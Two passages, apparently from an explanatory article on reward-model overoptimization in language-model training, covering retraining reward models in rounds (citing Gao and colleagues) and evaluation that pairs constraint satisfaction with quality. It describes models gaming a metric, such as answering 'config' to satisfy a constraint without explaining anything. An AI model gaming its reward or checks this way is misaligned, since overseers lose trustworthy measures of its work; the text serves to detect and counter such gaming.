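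Retraining the reward model on fresh human judgements should also help, because it corrects mistakes about the kinds of answers the language model has started to write. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by *βd* log *k*, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. They derived this from their curve without testing it, and expected it to fail when the rounds became very short.

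Finally, evaluators should report quality beside constraint satisfaction, preferably for the same answers. The share of answers that meet every constraint and also reach a set quality rating is harder to inflate than either average, because it excludes both "config", which meets the constraint but explains nothing, and a good explanation that ignores the constraint. Someone should also read a few dozen of the answers that newly pass. A person can see without a rubric that "config" doesn't explain a function, and expert testers at OpenAI noticed that something about the GPT-4o update was wrong when the metrics hadn't shown it.
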